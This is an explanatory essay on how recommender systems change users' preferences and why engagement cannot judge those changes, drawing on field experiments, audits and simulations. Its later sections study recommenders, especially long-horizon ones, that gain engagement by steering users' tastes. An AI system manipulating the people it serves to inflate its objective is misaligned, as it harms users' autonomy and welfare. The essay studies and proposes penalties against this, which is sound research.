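# Telling desirable from undesirable preference change in recommender systems

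## What a recommender does to preferences, and why engagement cannot judge it

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a very large stock. The Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News all work this way. People's tastes change while they use these systems, and partly because they use them. Some of the changes look like ordinary growth, as when a friend with a good record collection turns someone into a jazz listener. Others look more like damage. Telling them apart is hard, partly because researchers in different fields mean different things by "preference", and partly because platforms usually judge recommenders by engagement, which does not measure whether a change of taste is good or bad. Engagement is the clicks, likes, replies and watching time that a recommender records and that its designers usually train it to increase.

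### How a recommender ranks

Companies keep most of the details private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common design from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaks. Automated moderation first removes items in forbidden categories. An algorithm that uses little computation then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 plausible candidates. A more demanding model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. A last step adjusts the order so that, for example, ten clips about one scandal do not fill the screen. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) explains this last step by noting that a monotonous feed may engage people more in the short term but wear out their interest in the platform.

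The score is mostly a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(reply) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

Each Pr is a model's estimate of the probability that this user will respond in that way if shown this item. The company sets the weights. Real formulas also include terms that don't predict user responses, such as a penalty for suspected low-quality news, and Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

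In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the weights behind its "For You" feed. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link, against −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability of an action, not a count of past likes or reports. A like is on average more than a thousand times as probable as a report, so a report needs a large weight to noticeably affect the total.

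Some made-up probabilities show what the weights do. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a saxophone solo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. On those two terms the solo scores 0.100 + 0.005 = 0.105. The same user has a 4% chance of liking an insulting political post, a 3% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, which gives 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.023, or about 0.147. The insult ranks higher, although the user is five times likelier to like the solo. (The full sum has about sixty terms, on the reading of the code in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a personal blog, and several adjustments follow it.)

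The probabilities come from records of what this user and others did before. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that many systems assume people who behave alike also like the same things, and that the industry has largely dropped explicit ratings because they predict behaviour less well. So the system shows something, records the response, updates its estimates and shows something else. The user's preferences can change during this process. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before a preference and produces it, so a person may start to like a kind of video because they have watched a lot of it.

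### Four invented users

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev are hypothetical users of the same video app. At the start of the year, each watches half an hour a day. By summer, each watches an hour a day, and their likes, replies and shares have also doubled.

Ana came to the app for pop songs. It also recommended some jazz, which she found dull at first, then interesting, and now loves. Ben used to dislike outrage clips, in which a stranger behaves badly and commenters attack them. He now watches them most nights and usually regrets it the next morning. Carla had wanted to become a runner for years, and she took up running after the app showed her fitness videos. Dev was regularly shown posts about an out-group, a group he doesn't belong to. He has come to despise its members and is content with that.

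A feed like Dev's is plausible. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking against a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to out-groups, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political out-group. The audit leaves open whether such feelings become a lasting disposition like Dev's.

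### What "preference" can mean

Philosophers usually treat a preference as a subjective comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "A prefers X to Y", which distinguishes it from a desire for a single thing. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but recommender designers come close in practice, because their systems infer a user's preferences almost entirely from what the user does.

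Ben's example shows how much that leaves out. When a clip starts, he feels a momentary liking for it, which may be gone before the clip ends. He also has a disposition to choose, so on an ordinary evening he will tap an outrage clip rather than the cookery video next to it. He has a considered goal, to be asleep by eleven. He also has values, such as treating strangers fairly, which bear on far more than what he watches. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), a paper on evaluating recommenders, distinguishes values, which are high-level and abstract, from goals, which are detailed enough to measure.

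The word "preference" is best kept for the disposition to like or choose one thing over another. Some of the literature uses it otherwise. Franklin and colleagues define it as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, so that Ben's habit and his considered aims would all count. That breadth suits a research programme that wants psychologists and economists in the same room. For judging a change it is awkward, because the interesting fact about Ben is that these things disagree. (His wish not to enjoy the clips is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences.)

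Field evidence suggests that such disagreement is common. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, surveyed 715 American users of X about their values and used a browser extension to collect their feeds. Posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow reflected their stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against those values. Replies seem to explain much of this. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the ranking algorithm appears to have learned heavily from them, and people often reply to posts they object to.

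The study was observational and used data from September and October 2024. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the feed no longer favours replies in that way. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports his claim that a boost for predicted replies to friends' posts cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, but the only support for that figure is his word. Even taken at face value, the study found only a gap between what people value and what they respond to. It did not track anyone's preferences over time, so it cannot show whether the feed changed them.

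### Three things that look like a preference shift

A preference shift is a change in a person's preferences over time, whatever its cause. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) lists behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences as separate things that displayed content can affect. A platform logs only behaviour, and different histories of mood, beliefs and preferences can produce the same log.

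A recommender can change what people choose by changing their beliefs, even if their underlying preferences stay the same. Suppose Carla watches a video claiming that her shoes ruin the knees, and she buys another brand. She still wants healthy knees, as she did before. If she learns that the claim is false and goes back to her old shoes, then the belief caused the switch. If she had come to want the new brand for its own sake, the correction would not change her choice.

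A passing mood can also change what people choose without changing their preferences. Someone who plays only sad songs for two weeks after a break-up may have the same taste in music as before. The obvious check is to wait and see whether the sad songs stop, but this works poorly when the recommender treats those two weeks as evidence of a lasting taste and keeps recommending sad songs into the third month.

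Of the things that can be mistaken for preference change, the one most specific to recommenders is an improvement in the system's estimate of what a user likes. Ana might have loved jazz since childhood. If the app didn't discover this until April, her watching time would rise from then on, just as it would if the app had given her a taste for jazz, even though only the app's estimate of her had changed. The two cases differ in how she would have responded to the same jazz clip in January, and nobody can tell that from a log with no jazz clips before April.

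The distinction between a real preference change and something that only looks like one is not sharp. If behaviour can produce preferences, a mood or false belief that lasts long enough to form a habit may leave a real preference behind after it ends. An assessor who attributes an apparent preference change to a mood or false belief therefore cannot assume that the same explanation will hold six months later.

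### Why engagement assigns no value to a shift

Engagement can misrepresent what a person wants even when their tastes never change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on filtering and authenticity, makes the same point about video. A person with no preference between two kinds of video may watch one clip only because it was eye-catching, and the behavioural signal would look the same as if they had preferred it.

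Kleinberg and colleagues model the chips example by dividing the user into two parts. The forward-looking part wants only a certain number of items. The other part is impulsive, and after each item, with probability p, it takes the next one before the forward-looking part can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the forward-looking part's gains as the user's real welfare, a substantive choice that a critic might dispute.

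The table applies their rules to illustrative numbers. Each wanted item is worth 1.5 to the user, unwanted items are worth nothing, and every item takes time that would be worth 1 to the user if spent elsewhere.

| Feed | Wanted items, on average | Unwanted extras, p/(1−p) | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| More worth watching, p = 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | +7 |
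| Harder to put down, p = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| Harder still, p = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

Two of the feeds produce 14-item sessions, so session length does not distinguish them, even though the user is far better off with one than the other. In the last row, a user who foresees how the evening will go does not open the app. The model explains in this way why some people use a platform more and more and then abruptly delete their accounts.

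The discussion so far concerns fixed tastes. Even a signal that tracked exactly how much each item satisfied the user's present preferences would not solve the problem, and the model Carroll and colleagues use shows why. They write a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ, one for each feature that content can have, and the chosen item as a matching list xₜ. The value of the engagement is uₜ · xₜ, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Over a year, the recommender's total is the sum of uₜ · xₜ across all the items.

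Suppose there are two features, music and outrage. In January a user's preferences are (0.8, 0.1), the app shows pure music, and the score is 0.8. By June the preferences are (0.1, 0.8), the app shows pure outrage, and the score is again 0.8. Had the user ended at (0.1, 0.9), June would have scored higher than January. The sum measures each item against the user's preferences at that moment and never compares June's preferences with January's, so it subtracts nothing for the reversal. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided the user stayed engaged. Whether training gives a system an incentive to do this is a separate question. The sum also gives no credit for desirable changes, so Carla's running adds nothing to it beyond the minutes she spent watching.

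Tracking retention over years can reveal some undesirable preference changes but not all, because retention still reflects how people respond with the preferences they have by then. People who regret what an app has done to them press "not interested" or leave, so a company may well detect the change in Ben eventually. It cannot detect the change in Dev this way, because by his current preferences he has nothing to complain about and no reason to press anything. It may even misjudge the change in Carla if she uses the app less next year because she is out running during the hour she now spends on fitness videos.

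### The order of the questions

Engagement rises equally in all four cases, so an assessor needs other evidence to tell them apart. The first step is to identify the cause. Ana's tastes may have shifted because she has a new flatmate who plays the trumpet. An induced shift is only the part of a shift that would not have happened without the recommender, or under a different one. This definition depends on a comparison, so the assessor must next choose a baseline, such as how Ana's tastes would have changed with no recommender, with a chronological feed, or with a rival's product.

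Once the size of the induced shift is known, an assessor has to evaluate it, and it matters whose preferences they use. Dev in January might have been appalled by Dev in June, who is perfectly happy. Asking what users want to want helps with Ben, who wishes he did not enjoy the clips, and with Carla, who wanted to enjoy running before she did. It helps less with Dev if he endorses his contempt. In his case, the assessor has to examine how the change came about, including whether the feed bypassed his judgement. They then have to examine its effects on him and on the people he now despises, who may never have used the app.

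The last question is who has the authority to call any of these changes an improvement: the user, the company, a regulator or somebody else. It comes last because the earlier answers show what there is to decide, although whoever picked the baseline has already used some of that authority.

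## Establishing that the recommender caused the shift

If Ana starts watching more jazz, the app may have discovered her taste, it may have changed her taste, or she may have changed for some other reason. More than one of these can happen at once, which makes it harder to say how much of the shift in her taste the app caused.

### Why a log cannot settle it

Suppose the app showed Ana ten jazz clips in January and she watched two of them to the end. In June it showed her forty and she finished thirty-two, so her completion rate rose from 20% to 80%. Perhaps she always liked piano trios and disliked big bands, and the app started with big bands and gradually moved to piano trios. Perhaps she came to like jazz because of her flatmate, who plays the trumpet. Or five months of jazz clips may have taught her to enjoy it. The log would be the same in all three cases, because it doesn't record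 whether her taste changed or what changed it.

| Explanation | January log | June log | June's clips, had she seen them in January | June's clips, had the app shown her no jazz before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app learned her taste | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| She changed unaided | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The app changed her taste | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The app's designers could have got the January figure by showing Ana a random mix of jazz at the start. The last column is harder to fill because it describes Ana as she would have been after the same spring without the clips, which they couldn't learn from any amount of extra logging.

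### Changing part of a feed at random

Random assignment lets researchers estimate how users' preferences would have changed without the recommendations. Suppose they randomly assign two thousand new users to feeds with or without jazz clips. Other influences, such as a musical flatmate, should affect both groups about equally, so any difference in their liking for jazz that is too large for chance comes from the clips. The researchers must measure both groups in the same way, for instance with a survey or an identical set of test clips. Differences in clicks on users' own feeds would mostly reflect how much jazz each group was shown. The result is also an average, so it can establish that the clips changed the group's liking for jazz by ten points without establishing that they changed any particular user's.

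Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that experiments like this usually need the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran one without it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered the "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as partisan animosity and opposition to bipartisanship, and the extension targeted posts with at least four. After three days with the ordinary feed, one group spent a week with these posts pushed far down, and another spent a week with extra ones inserted. Each group had its own controls with unaltered feeds.

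The team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives the full figures. Pushing the posts down cut exposure to them by 91% and left users 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Inserting such posts raised exposure by 23% and left users 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are less likely to have guessed the purpose and answered to please the researchers.

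Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with three years or more of the long-run rise in American partisan animosity. That comparison is easy to over-read because they measured the effects the day after the experiment, while the long-run rise has built up and lasted. Some of the effects did fade. Anger and sadness moved by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in short surveys placed inside the feed, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. Sharing, liking and time on X did not change detectably in either group, so a company that tracked only engagement would have missed the change in feeling.

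Coldness towards an out-group is close to what happened to Dev, so this experiment bears most directly on him. It supports the claim that a feed's mix of posts can slightly increase such contempt within a week. It does not show that X's own ranking had made anyone more hostile than a different feed would have, because every control group stayed on X's ranking.

Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram found much less. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, during the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For the treatment group, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such content made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. None of the eight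 measures of attitude changed detectably, and the study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another). Treated users did engage less with like-minded posts in total, but they engaged with a larger proportion of those they still saw, as one would expect if the supply had shrunk and their taste for such posts had not changed.

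Another experiment in the series removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), this cut the proportion of political news by more than half. Users knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. A feed can evidently change what people know without much changing their attitudes, which is one reason to measure the two separately.

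*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes YouTube experiments that gave participants a starting video and a manipulated set of recommendations to choose from. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but a survey after five videos found minimal change in their political attitudes. The starting video did affect moderates' attitudes, so the survey could detect a change. However, five videos is very little exposure, and the researchers say their design cannot rule out radicalisation over longer periods or among especially susceptible people.

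### Displayed ratings and reported enjoyment

All these experiments took political attitudes as their main outcome. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring taste. It reports three laboratory experiments on whether a system's predicted rating affects the rating a person then gives. In the two that used television programmes, participants saw a prediction, watched the programme and rated it straight afterwards. In one version, described in the team's slides, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, some participants saw a prediction 1.5 stars too high or too low, while others saw an accurate one or none.

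Participants' own ratings moved towards the displayed prediction, in proportion to how much it had been distorted. Psychologists call this anchoring. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, which suggests that people were treating the prediction as information and not just echoing a number they had recently seen.

It is less clear that anyone's taste changed. The 2013 paper treats a preference as something a person constructs when asked, and on that view changing the rating also changes the preference. In a later paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same researchers describe the effect as a distortion of what people report. A score given minutes after viewing cannot show whether the viewer would pick the programme over a rival a month later with no rating shown, which would be a better test of a change in taste.

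When a predicted rating influences the rating a user gives, the distorted rating goes back into the system's data. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives 3.5 instead. The system's error looks like 1 star when it was 1.5. So asking users for explicit ratings does not fully solve the attribution problem, because the system has already influenced their answers.

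### Switching the whole feed

A forced-switch experiment also assigns people at random, but it replaces one complete feed with another. This makes it a better test of a product as people actually use it. However, the posts, their order and the time people spend all change at once, so it is harder to tell which feature caused the shift.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months during the 2020 election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). They hypothesised, among other things, that this would reduce polarisation (Tech Policy Press, *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*). Participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time each day than the average US monthly user, while those on the chronological feed spent only 37% more, according to the NYU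 Center for Social Media and Politics. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% fewer uncivil posts and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Polarisation and political knowledge, however, did not change significantly. The two changes in content might have pushed attitudes in opposite directions, and comparing whole feeds cannot separate their effects.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest another reason for the null result. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished. About three quarters had been on the algorithmic feed beforehand. Because feeds were assigned at random, the study tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

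Switching the algorithm on moved opinion in a conservative direction. People who switched scored 4.7 percentage points higher than those who stayed on the chronological feed on a measure of how far they shared Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, and neither switch changed party identification or hostility between the parties.

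The accounts that people follow may explain the asymmetry. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative accounts, particularly those of activists. By the end, if they had switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would not undo those follows, so part of its influence would remain. If this is right, the Meta experiments may have come too late, because they turned the algorithm off for people who had already chosen accounts to follow while using it.

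Existing differences between users could also explain the asymmetry. People who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could account for some of it.

These results also mix several kinds of change. An opinion about a criminal investigation depends heavily on beliefs about the facts, while a ranking of policy priorities is closer to a preference. The new follows are ambiguous in the same way as Ana's jazz. The attitude effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, so some of these users may have discovered accounts they would have enjoyed all along.

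Milli and colleagues point out that ranking can also shape attitudes indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of post and so changing what people produce. Experiments that alter the feeds of a few thousand people cannot detect this effect, because everyone who makes posts carries on as before. If ranking rewards outrage across a whole platform, the control group sees the extra outrage too.

### Auditing the algorithm

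An auditor can experiment on the software even when experimenting on people isn't possible. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) writes a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the data on all the users it learned from, and τ is the record of the user in question. Most measures of harm use only the output, so a narrow feed looks like the algorithm's fault even if the user watches only dog videos no matter what else the app suggests. A counterfactual audit changes either D or τ, holds the other fixed, and checks what the algorithm recommends next.

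*Reachability* concerns the user's own record. The auditor may change up to B of the user's ratings, for some agreed number B, and looks for the changes that make a given item most likely to appear:

reachability of item k = max over permitted τ′ of Pr(A(D′, τ′) = k)

Suppose no change to five of Ben's ratings, once included in the training data, raises his chance of being shown a cookery video above 2%. Then a feed full of outrage clips is poor evidence of what Ben likes, because he could hardly have got anything else. *Stability* measures how much Ben's feed can change when his own record stays the same but the records of up to a set number of other people change. If editing ten strangers' histories turns his feed from cookery to outrage, the change in his feed need not reflect any change in Ben.

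Audits can therefore help show whether the system was following the user, but they cannot establish that the user changed, because they record only recommendations. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) used automated Twitter accounts that had no political leaning and differed in the first accounts they followed. Bots that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre, as did the posts they shared. The bots had no preferences to change, but in a log the ones that drifted would look like people whose politics were changing.

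### Simulating the user

Simulation also replaces the person. Researchers write a rule for how a user's tastes respond to recommendations, then run it together with a recommender. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) describe one such model, built with Dimitris Kalimeris, in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* The system scores each item for each user and picks items at random, favouring those with higher scores. A parameter β sets how strongly it favours them. Users "drift", meaning that a recommendation makes them like an item slightly more if it already suits them and slightly less if it doesn't. The team proved that even with mild drift, the process has no fixed point at which tastes stop changing. In their simulations, the probability of liking an item climbs towards 1 if its score starts positive and falls towards 0 if it starts negative, and a higher β strengthens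 the effect.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows where this comes from. Ana's score for jazz is s, and her chance of liking a jazz clip is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). She starts at s = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance. Each clip she sees multiplies the score by 1.05, so after fifty clips s is about 2.3 and her chance is 91%. If the recommender had shown her only ten clips in that time, her chance would be 58%. If she had started at −0.2, her chance after fifty clips would be 9%.

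If her score also moves a tenth of the way back to its starting value after each clip, it settles at 0.4, which is a 60% chance, however many clips she sees. The recommender is the same in both cases. The runaway result depends on assuming that tastes reinforce themselves and that nothing pulls them back.

Jiang and colleagues had analysed a similar loop in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), where they worried about interests that move ever further from their starting point. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, say that in both models opinion drifts whether or not the user clicks. In their own model, a recommendation directly affects only users who click on it, and everyone feels some pull back towards their original opinion. Users can also resist, becoming less likely to click each time their opinion strays too far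 from where it began. If the recommendations stay far enough from that original opinion, the user eventually stops clicking and the recommender's direct influence ends. This assumes that people notice the drift and want to stay as they were, which is hardly true of Carla, though it may be of Ben.

A simulation can therefore establish that a recommender would amplify tastes if users behaved in a certain way, but experiments on people are needed to test whether they do. Bhagat and colleagues report an experiment in which a real video platform ranked borderline nudity lower for users who had been seeing a lot of it. Overall engagement rose by 2%. This result concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether anyone's tastes had drifted in the way the model assumes.

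### How much, for how long, and of what

The positive and null results are more compatible than they look. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on political attitudes of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations on X, while Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more on Facebook. Facebook could therefore have had an effect of similar size that the study did not detect. This does not prove that it did, because the two teams asked different questions on different platforms. But even a small average effect can matter when hundreds of millions of people use a platform.

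There is less evidence on how long these shifts last. The longest of these feed experiments ran for three months, while people may use a platform for a decade. Researchers measured attitudes while the altered feed was still running or very soon after it stopped, so apart from finding that anger and sadness faded on X, they learned little about whether a shift lasts once the altered feed is gone. It could last through the accounts that users kept following.

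Few of these experiments measured taste. Only the displayed-rating experiments measured how much people enjoyed something, and they did so within minutes. An assessor can therefore cite these experiments to support the claim that a feed contributed to a shift like Dev's, though the measured effects are far smaller than a slide into contempt. The experiments provide almost no evidence either way about Ana's jazz or Carla's running. A suitable test would recommend jazz to a random half of newcomers for several months, stop, wait, and then let both halves choose from the same unranked selection of music.

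## Measuring the shift against a baseline

An experiment like that takes months, and half the newcomers have to use the feed whose effects are in doubt. A company would rather know how a new recommender will change people's tastes before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating this from records the company already holds. Their method predicts how users' preferences would develop under the new recommender and under a chosen baseline, then calculates the difference.

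### Predicting preferences from past choices

Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from recorded choices by assuming a rule for how people choose. The chance that someone picks item x from a slate (the list on offer) is proportional to e raised to the power β(x · u), where x · u is the item's value to a person with preferences u, and β sets how consistently people pick what they value most. Suppose Ben values an outrage clip at 0.9 and a cookery video at 0.4. If the slate contains only those two, he picks the outrage clip 62% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 4.

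Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, because we can't tell from Ben's choices alone whether he strongly prefers the clip or slightly prefers it and chooses consistently. He would also pick the clip 62% of the time if β were 4 and he valued it only 0.125 more than the cookery video. Carroll and colleagues accept that designing a good rule for real users will be difficult. When they deliberately gave their model a somewhat wrong rule, its estimates stayed close to the best achievable, though they got worse as the rule moved further from the truth.

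They then train a neural network on past slates and choices. The network outputs preferences the user might have at the next step, with a probability for each. The choice rule turns these into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users picked.

The trained network can then simulate users whom the new recommender has never served. The new recommender offers a slate, the network simulates a choice, and both go into the simulated user's history. The network re-estimates the preferences from the longer history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how users' preferences would change.

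A forecast that starts today will miss some effects, because the old recommender may already have changed people. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a person's initial preferences from their later choices. This lets the researchers rerun that person's history from the beginning under a different recommender. In their tests, the reruns were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

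### Scoring the deviation

The next step is to say which changes deserve concern. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change. They ask designers to name some courses of preference that they more or less trust, called *safe shifts*, and they measure how far a recommender takes people from those. Let uₜ be the preferences that the recommender induces at step t, and let vₜ be the preferences the same person would have had under the safe shift. If xₜ is the item the person picks from the recommender's slate, the score is

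D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

E is the average over random outcomes. At each step, D compares how much the person values the chosen item with how much they would have valued it under the baseline.

At one step in his feed, Ben picks a clip that scores 0.2 for music and 0.9 for outrage. The app has given him preferences of (0.1, 1.0) for these two features, and under the baseline they would have been (0.8, 0.3). The clip is worth 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.92 to him now. It would have been worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.43 under the baseline, so this step adds 0.49 to D.

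Now suppose the two features are sitcoms and running, and Carla has the same numbers. She picks a running video, which is worth 0.92 to her now and would have been worth 0.43 under the baseline. Her step also adds 0.49, although she had wanted for years to become a runner. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so no adjustment to it can separate them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) similarly found that they could make an objectionable influence in their formal examples seem desirable by changing the story but not the mathematics.

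D can also be zero or negative when preferences have changed a lot. In the table, Ben's two sets of preferences stay fixed and only the item he picks changes.

| Item picked (music, outrage) | Value to Ben now | Value under the baseline | Added to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly outrage (0.2, 0.9) | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| An even mix (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Mostly music (0.9, 0.2) | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.49 |

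An evening with one outrage clip and one music clip would therefore score zero, even though Ben's tastes have almost reversed. D measures only how much more the person values what they picked than their baseline self would have, although Carroll and colleagues call it a distance between shifts. They note that other measures could replace it.

Averaging can also make a preference look shifted when it matches many of the baseline outcomes. A random feed could lead the same person to many different tastes, and Carroll and colleagues average D over all of them. Suppose Ana would value a jazz clip at 0.9 in half of her possible baseline futures and at 0.1 in the other half, for an average of 0.5. If she actually values it at 0.9, the clip adds 0.4 to D, even though she would value it the same way in half of those futures. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for the side effects of artificial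 agents, deals with a similar problem by comparing the whole spread of outcomes with and without the agent. A company could make the same kind of comparison across its users.

### Penalising the deviation in training

Designers can also use D while training a recommender. They start from total engagement and subtract two penalties, one measured against the user's initial preferences and one against the preferences that the user would have developed with a random feed:

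total engagement − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(random)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. Each D already contains the item's value under current preferences, so regrouping the terms gives this for each step:

xₜ · uₜ + ν₁′ (xₜ · u₀) + ν₂′ (xₜ · rₜ)

Here u₀ stands for the initial preferences and rₜ for the random-feed preferences. Each new weight is the old one divided by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, which works as long as ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1. (The paper's pseudocode adds D where its derivation subtracts it, but only subtraction makes D a penalty.)

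In this form, training rewards the recommender for showing items that three versions of the user would value: the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been if shown a random feed. In the experiments, all three had equal weight. No term in the formula measures how far the user's preferences have moved.

Suppose both baselines put Carla at (0.8, 0.3). A running video scores 0.92 + 0.43 + 0.43 = 1.78, and a sitcom with features (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.29 + 0.78 + 0.78 = 1.85. At that step the penalised recommender scores higher by showing the sitcom, although she now values the running video about three times as much (0.92 against 0.29). By the same calculation, it would replace Ben's outrage clip with music, and he would probably be grateful the next morning.

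### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check an estimate. Each preference was a point on a circle, and the users' preferences initially clustered around 130°. At each step, users shifted their preferences slightly towards whatever would make their expected future feeds more enjoyable. They expected those feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one.

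The experimenters also built two attractor points into the circle by setting β to peak at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°, so users at those points chose more consistently than users nearby. Consistent users are easier to serve, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The long-horizon recommender, trained to maximise engagement summed over many future steps, pushed users strongly towards a single region, away from where they began. The myopic recommender, trained on the next response only, had a weaker effect of the same kind. With a random feed, users drifted towards the opposite attractor and stayed more spread out. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings need not have this property. The experiment therefore tests whether D detects such a shift, but does not measure how often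 such shifts occur on real platforms.

The table gives the results of what they call oracle training and evaluation, in which the researchers had full access to the simulated users and to the true rule by which their preferences changed. Each figure is the total value of the items that users picked, averaged over 1,000 runs. (Some sums differ slightly from their parts because of rounding.)

| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
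|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised long-horizon training produced the most engaged users and the lowest sum. Its users valued their feed at 7.49, but under their initial preferences they would have valued the same items at slightly below zero. D against the random feed is the engagement column minus the random-feed column. It is 8.58 for this recommender, 3.70 for the unpenalised myopic one and 0.71 for the penalised long-horizon one. Against initial preferences, D for the penalised long-horizon recommender is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so its users liked their feed less than they would have at the start.

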